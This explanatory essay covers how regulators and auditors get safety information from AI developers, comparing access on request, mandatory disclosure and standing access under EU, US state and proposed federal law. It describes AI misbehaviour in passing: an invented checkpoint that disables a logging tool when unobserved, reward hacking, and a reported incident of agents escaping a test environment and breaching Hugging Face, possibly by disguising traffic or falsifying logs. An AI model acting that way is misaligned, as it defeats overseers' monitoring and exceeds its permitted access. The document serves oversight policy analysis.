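# Mandatory disclosure or access on request: how outside auditors get safety information from AI developers

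## Who oversees AI developers, and three ways information reaches them

Oversight of AI developers means checking, from outside a company, whether its AI systems are safe and whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. The company holds most of the information an overseer needs, including what it trained a model on, which tests it ran, which went badly and what it changed afterwards. An outsider starts with what the developer has published and what anyone can learn by using the product.

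Safety information can get from an AI developer to an overseer in three ways. The overseer can ask for it, the developer can be required to disclose it, or the overseer can go into the company and look for it. People who want outside checks on AI developers disagree about which of these should be the rule, partly because each assigns blame differently when important information doesn't reach the overseer.

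### The parties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how outside audits of the most advanced AI companies should work. It uses "developer" to mean a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models from scratch or significantly extends what existing models can do. A bank that uses someone else's model in its customer-service chat is not a developer in this sense.

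The outsiders who check developers are regulators, hired auditors and independent evaluators. A regulator is a public body whose powers come from law, such as the AI Office inside the European Commission. Regulators may have others do the testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise the AI Office on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should have.

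A hired auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard and reports a conclusion, much as an accountant does with a company's books. An independent evaluator designs and runs tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One organisation may do both. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

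Evaluators mostly work on the terms developers offer. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with the Astra model before its release, but gave it four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that 20 business days or more are often needed. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

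Developers and would-be auditors also describe the auditor's job differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's own expertise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well, because confirming claims achieves little when a company makes almost no claims. An auditor who only confirms a company's claims has no particular reason to look for information the company left out.

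### What a developer holds

Developers first train a model on a very large dataset. They then shape its behavior in a later phase, called post-training, partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score (the reward) for each attempt. This process produces many records. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of sources that an auditor might want, and the table groups those most directly relevant to safety.

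| Record | What it contains | What an overseer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | Scores, prompts, scoring rules and raw outputs from the developer's own tests | Which hazards the company looked for, and which it found |
| Training data and reward design | Example answers, practice tasks and the rules for scoring attempts | Whether training itself taught or rewarded a bad habit |
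| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the model from different points in training | When a behaviour appeared, and when it faded |
| Monitoring logs | Records of the model's conduct in use, inside and outside the company | Misbehaviour that no test provoked |
| Incident records | Reports of failures, user complaints and warnings from outside researchers | What went wrong and how the company responded |
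| Decision notes | Minutes, approval emails and escalation threads | What managers knew when they approved a release |
| Staff knowledge | Reasons, doubts and half-finished work that nobody wrote down | Where to look in everything above |

Some information about training has no real substitute. For example, a model may begin to score well during training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, a fault known as reward hacking. The developer may repair the scoring and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add examples meant to overwrite the habit. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that each repair can be reasonable while the series becomes an optimisation process in its own right. After enough repairs, the developer may be selecting for models that no longer show the warning signs, whether or not the underlying fault has gone.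 An evaluator with only the finished model can't count the repairs, which would appear in the record of the developer's decisions. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and intends to carry out training-run assessments itself, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for how much an overseer can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added two new ones.

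With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and study the outputs. One bad output is enough to prove that a fault exists. But this kind of testing is a poor way to show that a fault is absent, because nobody can try every possible input and the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of.

*White-box access* lets the auditor read the model's weights (the numbers set in training), activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a particular input) and gradients (how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly), and train the model further. With gradients, the auditor can search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. Further training can restore abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a language model's safety training almost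 entirely.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations might show no pandering, but the auditor could also try to train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the auditor has much stronger reason to think the model will not pander on that basis.

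Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and takes many forms. For example, an auditor might see the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. Auditors can also have what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets them run any analysis on the model through an interface the developer provides, but not copy the weights.

*Outside-the-box access* covers the material surrounding a model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own tests. Auditors who know which tests the company has already run can spend their time on others. An auditor who knows that the training answers came from an unrepresentative group has a clue about which biases to test for.

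These kinds of access provide different information, so outside-the-box access is not simply the highest level. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, an auditor needs white-box access to examine a model's internals and outside-the-box access to review data or methods, and neither includes the other. An auditor could have all the weights of a released model and still not know that the company had tested an earlier version and disliked the result.

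How much access is enough depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), advice from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that access to inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher testing whether a system discriminates unlawfully. It also cites a commenter who argued that assessing the damage a stolen model could do requires the level of access the thief would have.

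Evaluators usually get access closer to the bottom of the range. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers access to the model, information about the model and time separately, and finds that evaluators are often short of all three. Many can only query the model, sometimes with a view of its written-out reasoning. They receive limited information that is often impossible to verify, and they have days, not weeks. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, still described black-box access as typical, though it relied on academic work and made no count of its own. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of published evaluation reports, found that most leave out the level and type of access, so readers often cannot tell what the evaluator saw.

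### The three arrangements

All of these labels describe how much an overseer can see. The three arrangements differ in who has to act first, which the labels don't specify.

Under *access on request*, the developer gives the overseer what it asks for and need not volunteer anything more, so the overseer has to know what to ask for. Current practice resembles a weak version of this. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts and have considerable influence over the timing and scope of the work. A developer in that position can also decline a request.

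Under a *duty to disclose*, the developer must hand over safety-relevant information without being asked. The duty needs a limit, or the overseer would receive more than it could review, so it usually covers only *material* information, meaning information important enough that it could change the overseer's decision. A developer that leaves out a material fact has committed an *omission*, which is different from stating a falsehood.

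Under *standing access*, the overseer can search the developer's systems and records without making a separate request each time. Banking has a version of this. The New York Federal Reserve places a team inside every major bank in the city, and a commenter cited by NTIA proposed that practice as a model. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer on these terms, in principle with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both included this role in public pledges in September 2026.

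An overseer can combine the arrangements, and the distinctions between them are not always clear. For example, a request for "everything that bears on safety" is close to a duty to disclose, because the developer has to decide what bears on safety.

### An invented case

In this made-up case, a developer is some weeks into post-training a new model when one of its safety teams tests a checkpoint. The team finds that the model switches off a logging tool to finish a task sooner when its instructions suggest that nobody is watching. The team writes a two-page note. Engineers fix the scoring, which had rewarded speed no matter how the model achieved it, add examples in which the model leaves the logging alone, and continue training from there. The checkpoint never leaves the company, and the final model passes the test that the checkpoint failed. The developer then hires an auditor under a contract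 to review only the released model.

SecureBio assesses versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy, which makes sense because the public will use that version. Such a review excludes the checkpoint by design.

The note may still matter for two reasons, although the repair may have worked. First, Apollo Research suggests that a tendency may appear partway through training and then become hidden before the final version, so that tests of the final version miss it. Apollo says that it is very uncertain about this, and that nobody has yet seen a fully deceptive model emerge in the wild. Second, as long as the checkpoint exists on the company's servers, staff can run it and a thief can copy it. This section therefore assumes that the note is material and that an auditor who read it would at least have run more tests.

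Under access on request, the auditor receives the released model and truthful answers to its questions. The developer can completely answer "What did your own tests of this model show?" without mentioning the note. The auditor then truthfully reports that a three-week review found no evidence of the hazard. Brundage and colleagues, who sort audits into four levels of assurance, give a similar sentence as a typical conclusion at the lowest level, and they list undisclosed systems and training runs among the things an audit at that level cannot detect. The developer has broken no rule. Any fault lies with the auditor, who could have asked about earlier checkpoints, or with whoever agreed to so narrow a contract. The developer would be at fault if the auditor had asked whether any version of the model had ever interfered with monitoring and the developer had said no, because that answer would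 be false.

Under a duty to disclose, the developer must send the note even though nobody asked for it. The narrow contract is no excuse, because the duty depends on what the developer knows. If the developer doesn't send the note, it is at fault for the omission. It can argue that it thought the matter was closed once the final model passed, or that the manager who compiled the disclosures had never heard of the test. Whoever drafts the duty therefore has to decide whether a company "knows" what one of its teams knows. If the team had never run the test, the developer would have had no note to send and would have broken no duty, but the auditor would be just as uninformed.

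With standing access, nobody sends the note to the auditor; it sits in a folder the auditor can open. The auditor may come across it while reading test results, hear about it from an engineer, or never find it among thousands of other documents. The auditor is at fault for missing a note in an open folder, but the developer is at fault if it had moved the note out of reach. If the team only reported its finding aloud, it is hard to say that anyone is at fault, unless another rule requires the developer to keep records. The contract can also cause trouble, because an auditor who may search everything but is hired to review one model could reasonably never look at the checkpoints. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem at their second-highest level of assurance by treating all of the company's activities as in scope unless someone shows otherwise, though in January 2026 they thought such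 audits were at least very difficult to carry out.

### Telling an overseer and telling the public

The public does not read the note in any of these versions. Disclosing information to an overseer is separate from publishing it. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "transparency" for what a company tells the public. They would let auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted reports, while the full text goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Government review can be even more private. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the US administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release, and that only a few people had seen the framework itself.

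A developer may fear that disclosure would hand trade secrets to rivals or show criminals how to get round a safeguard. This worry is serious if the information is published. It is weaker if the information goes only to an overseer bound by confidentiality, but some risk remains. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk information by keeping it on its own machines, but once an evaluator has learned a short secret, no technical control can take it back, and the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

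An overseer that gains access to information may still not be free to publish it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk. The two-page note could easily fit both descriptions, so an auditor who had it might have to publish a conclusion about the model without the finding that led to it.

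## What present law makes developers publish, report or hand over when asked

Developers can decline to sign contracts that would give evaluators access, but lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made some disclosure compulsory. The American states mostly require developers to publish certain documents and report certain incidents whether or not anyone asks. The EU imposes similar duties but also gives its regulator broad powers to ask for more. None of these laws gives an overseer standing access to a developer's systems.

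### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls in this category. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The notice gives little information about how the model behaves.

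Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so unwanted model behavior in the laboratory that causes no harm falls outside the definition.

Much of the information about training and testing falls under Article 53(1)(a) instead. The developer must write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and keep it up to date. It does not have to send this to anyone until the AI Office or a national authority asks. The duty to write it beforehand matters because a power to ask is of little use if the company has no records.

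Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

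A developer that ignores a request under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer, a request works like a duty to disclose, limited to the subject of the request. The Commission made its first binding requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over these models began.

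The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for developers to hand over more of the information without being asked. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter send the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time they place a model on the EU market, they also send a Model Report, which sets out the risks they assessed, the results and their reasons for going ahead. Any public version of these documents may be redacted, but the Office receives both in full unless national security law requires redactions.

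The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

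A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, which the public doesn't see, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must send this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

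All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but is not required to.

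SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the records behind a report. A developer that publishes a redacted document must keep the unredacted version for five years, but nothing in the AI chapter requires it to show that version to the office. California therefore depends heavily on what the developer chooses to put in a summary.

One provision limits that choice by barring developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. "Misleading" could cover a half-truth, such as a report that gives the one test a model passed and leaves out three it failed. The provision doesn't cover saying nothing, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It isn't limited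 to published statements, so a misleading answer to an auditor could also break the rule.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but with a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, which go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California, New York and Illinois now share a template of definitions, thresholds and structure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

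### What an auditor may see in Illinois

Illinois added a requirement for an outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier frameworks, under which developers assess themselves and disclose the results.

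Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

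The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. This is more than a right to have questions answered but less than standing access. Someone has to decide which materials are reasonably necessary, and the developer knows what exists, while the auditor may not. The provision mentions materials but not staff or computer systems, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on interviewing an engineer. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

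How much is "necessary" depends on what the auditor is checking. The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements; incident reporting is in a separate section. An auditor can still examine incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the developer must comply with its framework. The ban on misleading statements may help more, because an auditor would need to see test results, including any left out of the published summary, to judge whether that summary misleads.

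The right to access could be hard to enforce. The Act's list of failures that carry a penalty includes failing to have an audit "as required" but not withholding a document from the auditor. The Attorney General would therefore have to argue that an audit done without the necessary materials was not the audit the Act requires.

Illinois officials may see less than the auditor did. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still keep its redactions. They may therefore have to rely on the auditor's judgment of passages they can't read.

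### The federal bill and the voluntary accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) noted in December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most detailed proposal on auditors' access is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July as H.R. 9925.

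The bill provides for two kinds of outside checker. A large developer would hire an auditor each year, as in Illinois, but only to check whether it was complying with its framework. The auditor would have timely access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as to materials and records, which would settle the question of whether it could interview engineers. The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

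Under the House bill, the developer must give the verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, staff and systems. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this access as available "at any time", which sounds more like standing access than the bill's wording supports. The verifier must describe any material limit on what it could see, and its lead assessor must certify that the report omits no material information. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.

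The bill has a narrower honesty rule than California's for the transparency reports that developers publish. It forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression on a subject the report must cover. A manager who had never heard about a bad test result would not break that rule by leaving it out.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The original version would have blocked states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that Trahan had released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. If the bill doesn't pass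 before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

As introduced in 2025, California bill AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and another bill, SB 813, would have the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models.

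On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

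### The duties side by side

The table sorts the main duties by whether somebody has to ask. "OES" is California's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | Trigger | Unasked or on request | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 52 | Model meets the systemic-risk condition | Unasked | Commission | Two weeks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
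| EU AI Act, Art. 53(1)(a) | Request for technical documentation | On request | AI Office, national authorities | Set in the request | Same |
| EU AI Act, Art. 55 | Serious incident | Unasked | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Same |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 91 and 92 | Request for information or for access to the model | On request | Commission or its experts | Set in the request | Same |
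| EU Code of Practice | New framework or model | Unasked, signatories only | AI Office | Five business days for the framework; market release for the Model Report | None under the Code itself |
| California SB 53 | Release of a model | Unasked | Public | At or before release | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use | Unasked | OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Same |
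| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Unasked | OES | 15 days | Same |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | Unasked | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Unasked | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | Annual audit | Access to necessary materials | Auditor | During the audit | $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to have the audit |
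| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident | Unasked | Commerce Department | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifier's request | On request | Licensed verifier | "Timely" | $1 million per violation per day |

The deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which a company could take to mean the day its investigation concluded that one had occurred. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't wait for a final report.

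The note from the invented case, about a checkpoint that switched off a logging tool, could easily remain inside the company under all of these rules. Nobody was hurt, so the event doesn't count as a serious incident under EU rules. A safety team found the behaviour in a test, and California excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it. The transparency report summarises risk assessments of the released model, which passed. The Commission could still get the note by asking for test results from every checkpoint. An Illinois auditor would have a good claim to it if the developer's framework promised to test checkpoints, and a weaker one otherwise.

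### Did OpenAI have to report the July 2026 incident in California?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, say this did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 covers only incidents defined narrowly around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour "outside of an evaluation". They may be right that no report was required, but their summary makes the exclusion for evaluations broader than it is.

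The duty applies to incidents involving a frontier model, which SB 53 defines by the computing power used to train it. A model doesn't have to be on sale to qualify. Assuming at least one of the models involved passed the threshold, OpenAI had to report the incident if it fitted any of four categories.

The category *unauthorised access to model weights* covers viewing, altering or stealing a frontier model's weights, but only if death or bodily injury results. As far as is publicly known, the breach injured nobody, so the category doesn't cover it.

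*Loss of control.* Agents that leave their testing environment and attack another company are out of control in the ordinary sense, but this category also requires death or bodily injury. The legislature chose that limit deliberately. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists, among the amendments to the bill, narrowing some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm".

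*Harm from a catastrophic risk* is harder to assess because "catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, which include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The July breach resembles both.

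OpenAI could argue that such a risk materialises only when the 50 casualties or the billion dollars of damage occur. This is the stronger argument, because the size of the loss is part of the definition of the risk. Without it, any small theft by an AI agent might count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. The counterargument is that the risk was an unsupervised cyberattack, that one took place, and that the category requires only "harm", with no minimum amount.

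The last category covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour need not cause injury, but it must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Goyal and colleagues summarize the exclusion for evaluations too briefly. An incident that began in an evaluation is excluded only if the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. METR, which investigated the breach, described the test as a cyber evaluation, and a test of whether agents can hack a target is not obviously a test of whether they will deceive the company running it. The agents had also left the testing environment by the time they broke into Hugging Face, so it is harder to argue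 that they were still acting in the context of the test. A court would have some reason to read the exclusion narrowly, because the California Legislature instructed that the Act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

The incident must also meet two other conditions. First, the agents must have used "deceptive techniques" to subvert a control. Escaping a testing environment subverts a control, but it isn't necessarily deceptive. An agent that finds and uses an open network connection has deceived nobody. The description fits much better if the agent disguises its traffic or falsifies a log so that staff won't notice. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so whether this condition is met depends on what the agents did and how a court reads the term. Second, the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on a real company is good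 evidence of that, though OpenAI could reply that nothing about this attack suggested mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The incident doesn't fit the two categories that require an injury, and it probably doesn't fit the one about harm from a catastrophic risk. It might fit the deception category, but that depends on facts that were mostly in OpenAI's logs. The developer is the first to apply the definition, and if it decides that no report is due, the state may never see the facts that could prove it wrong. A developer that wrongly decides not to report has no good-faith defence under SB 53, although the law provides one for misleading statements. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's annual summary is anonymised.

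Whether the same breach would have to be reported under other rules depends on their definitions. SB 315 copies California's four categories almost word for word, so the same argument about deception would arise in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act bill lists "loss of control of such model" without requiring death or injury, so it would probably have given OpenAI 72 hours to report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, but the EU's duties may not cover a model that the developer has not yet placed on the European market.

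## The case for access on request

The European Commission's power to demand information and the verifier's right in the FRONTIER Act bill both require the developer to answer when the overseer asks. The first argument for making this the general rule is that it lets the overseer choose the evidence. Even an honest developer, if it decides what to send, will tend to send the work it has studied most and can explain best. An overseer who writes the questions can ask directly about the part of the developer's account that looks poorly supported.

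Specific requests also make it easier to tell whether the developer complied. Suppose an auditor asks for every test of deceptive behaviour the developer ran between March and June. If the developer sends thirteen and a fourteenth turns up later, it did not comply, whether or not the fourteenth was important. Under a duty to disclose, arguments about importance are hard to avoid, because the duty covers only material information.

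Access on request also limits how much sensitive material is shared. NTIA warns that outside access can expose trade secrets, details of safeguards, and personal data, such as the records of loan applicants in a test for biased lending advice. An overseer who asks for ten test results puts less of this information at risk than one who can open every folder.

Access on request also limits how much an overseer has to read. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that fears punishment for omissions has a reason to send everything, whereas an overseer working by request can start with an index and ask for whatever looks odd.

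### The buyer's duty to look

A similar rule, *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), has long applied to buyers. They are expected to inspect goods and ask about them, and they get little help if they do neither. *Due diligence* is the modern name for the investigation that someone relying on another's statements should make.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) is an early American case on silence in a bargain, though the silent party was the buyer. In February 1815 Hector Organ was bargaining in New Orleans for 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. Early one Sunday he learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Soon after sunrise he visited Francis Girault, a partner in the firm selling the tobacco, who hadn't heard. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. According to the sellers' lawyer, Organ said nothing. They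 made the deal, and the news raised the price by 30 to 50 percent. The next day the sellers took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

Chief Justice Marshall wrote that Organ did not have to volunteer the news, because the opposite rule would be hard to limit "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither side could say or do anything that tended to deceive the other. The jury should have decided whether Organ had done so, but the trial judge had told it to find for him, so the Court ordered a new trial.

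A footnote in the official report gives a practical reason for leaving buyers to look after themselves. It translates the French jurist Pothier, who wrote that courts seldom listened to buyers complaining of concealed defects, because trade would suffer if people could undo contracts too easily. Such buyers had to blame themselves for not finding out more. Pothier thought sellers had a greater duty in conscience than the courts enforced.

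*Laidlaw* supports access on request less than it first seems to. Marshall's reasoning assumed that both sides could have learned the news, and that news was about the market, not the tobacco itself. Nobody outside an AI developer can learn the results of its internal tests just by being more diligent. The Supreme Court also did not decide what silence means once somebody has asked. The sellers' lawyer called it "equivalent to a false answer", while Organ's lawyer replied that Girault had waived any right to an answer by not insisting on one. An overseer therefore needs both permission to ask and a rule that the developer must answer.

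Access on request is routine when whole companies are sold. The buyer's lawyers send a request list, which can run to hundreds of items, covering contracts, debts, lawsuits, taxes and staff. The seller puts the documents in a *data room*, now usually a secure website, and typically files them under the numbers on the list, so the buyer can see which entries are empty and ask why. Buyers usually also have the seller promise in the contract that certain facts are true, for example that nobody is suing the company except the people on an attached list. If a fact nobody asked about makes such a promise false, the buyer may have a claim, so the request list doesn't have to cover everything.

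### BarChris and the limits of management's word

American securities law has had to settle how much an investigator must do after asking for information. A company that sells securities to the public files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one it should have included. They can sue the company, its directors, its accountants and its underwriters (the investment banks that sell the securities).

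An underwriter can escape liability by persuading a court that it was "duly diligent" in collecting the facts, as Lenz explains in *The Underwriter's Duty of "Due Diligence" Under Section 11*. It must show that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable ground to believe that the statement was true and left out nothing material. The standard is the care that a prudent person takes in managing his own property. If an expert such as an auditor has certified the figures, the underwriter need only have had no reason to doubt them. The company itself has no such defence.

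In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), a federal judge in New York had to decide what counted as a reasonable investigation and found no earlier decision directly on the point. BarChris built bowling alleys and was chronically short of cash. In May 1961 it sold debentures, a kind of bond, to the public, and in October 1962 it filed for bankruptcy protection. The prospectus gave its unfilled orders as $6.9 million when the true figure was $2.4 million. It did not mention $386,615 in unpaid loans from the company's officers or serious arrears among its customers. The company also spent about $1.16 million of the proceeds in ways the prospectus did not disclose.

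The underwriters had asked about most of this. At meetings in March 1961 their lawyer, Ballard, said the figure for orders must be "hard and fast" and not "puffy". He asked whether there was any real chance that BarChris would have to take alleys back in future, and the treasurer, Kircher, said no. Kircher also said that BarChris had repaid its officers' loans and that the officers planned no more, but they lent it more money in April.

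A junior lawyer spent one day checking these answers. He asked for the company's major contracts and could later remember seeing only an insurance policy. He did not look at the contracts that supposedly accounted for the orders. He learned that nobody had written up the minutes of several executive committee meetings, but Kircher said these had dealt with "routine matters" and Ballard did not insist. Kircher had full notes, which recorded a long discussion of customers' late payments and a report that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

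A badly worded question can fail, as one did for BarChris's own lawyer, Grant. In one questionnaire, he asked each officer whether he owed money to BarChris, but not whether BarChris owed money to him. Grant later asked that aloud and was told that BarChris had repaid the officers' loans, but he did not ask again before they made new ones.

The District Court held that asking questions and accepting satisfactory answers was not enough. The judge reasoned that underwriters and company officers are in a sense on opposite sides, and that investors gain nothing from an underwriter who repeats what management says. He expected investigators to check what they could easily verify and "to test oral information by examining the original written record", though he did not demand a full audit. The accounting firm Peat, Marwick also fell short. Its accountant had spent 20½ hours looking for changes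 since the audit, but he read only the minutes the company gave him and did not know that an executive committee existed.

An AI auditor with a right to answers but no right to records would be in Ballard's position. The decision also shows why supporters of access on request distrust duties that depend on materiality. The judge ruled that overstating 1960 sales by $653,900 was not material but that errors of similar size in the balance sheet were, and he admitted that no one knows what influences the "average prudent investor". Under a duty to disclose, a developer's staff would similarly have to guess what would matter to an auditor before anyone had asked them anything.

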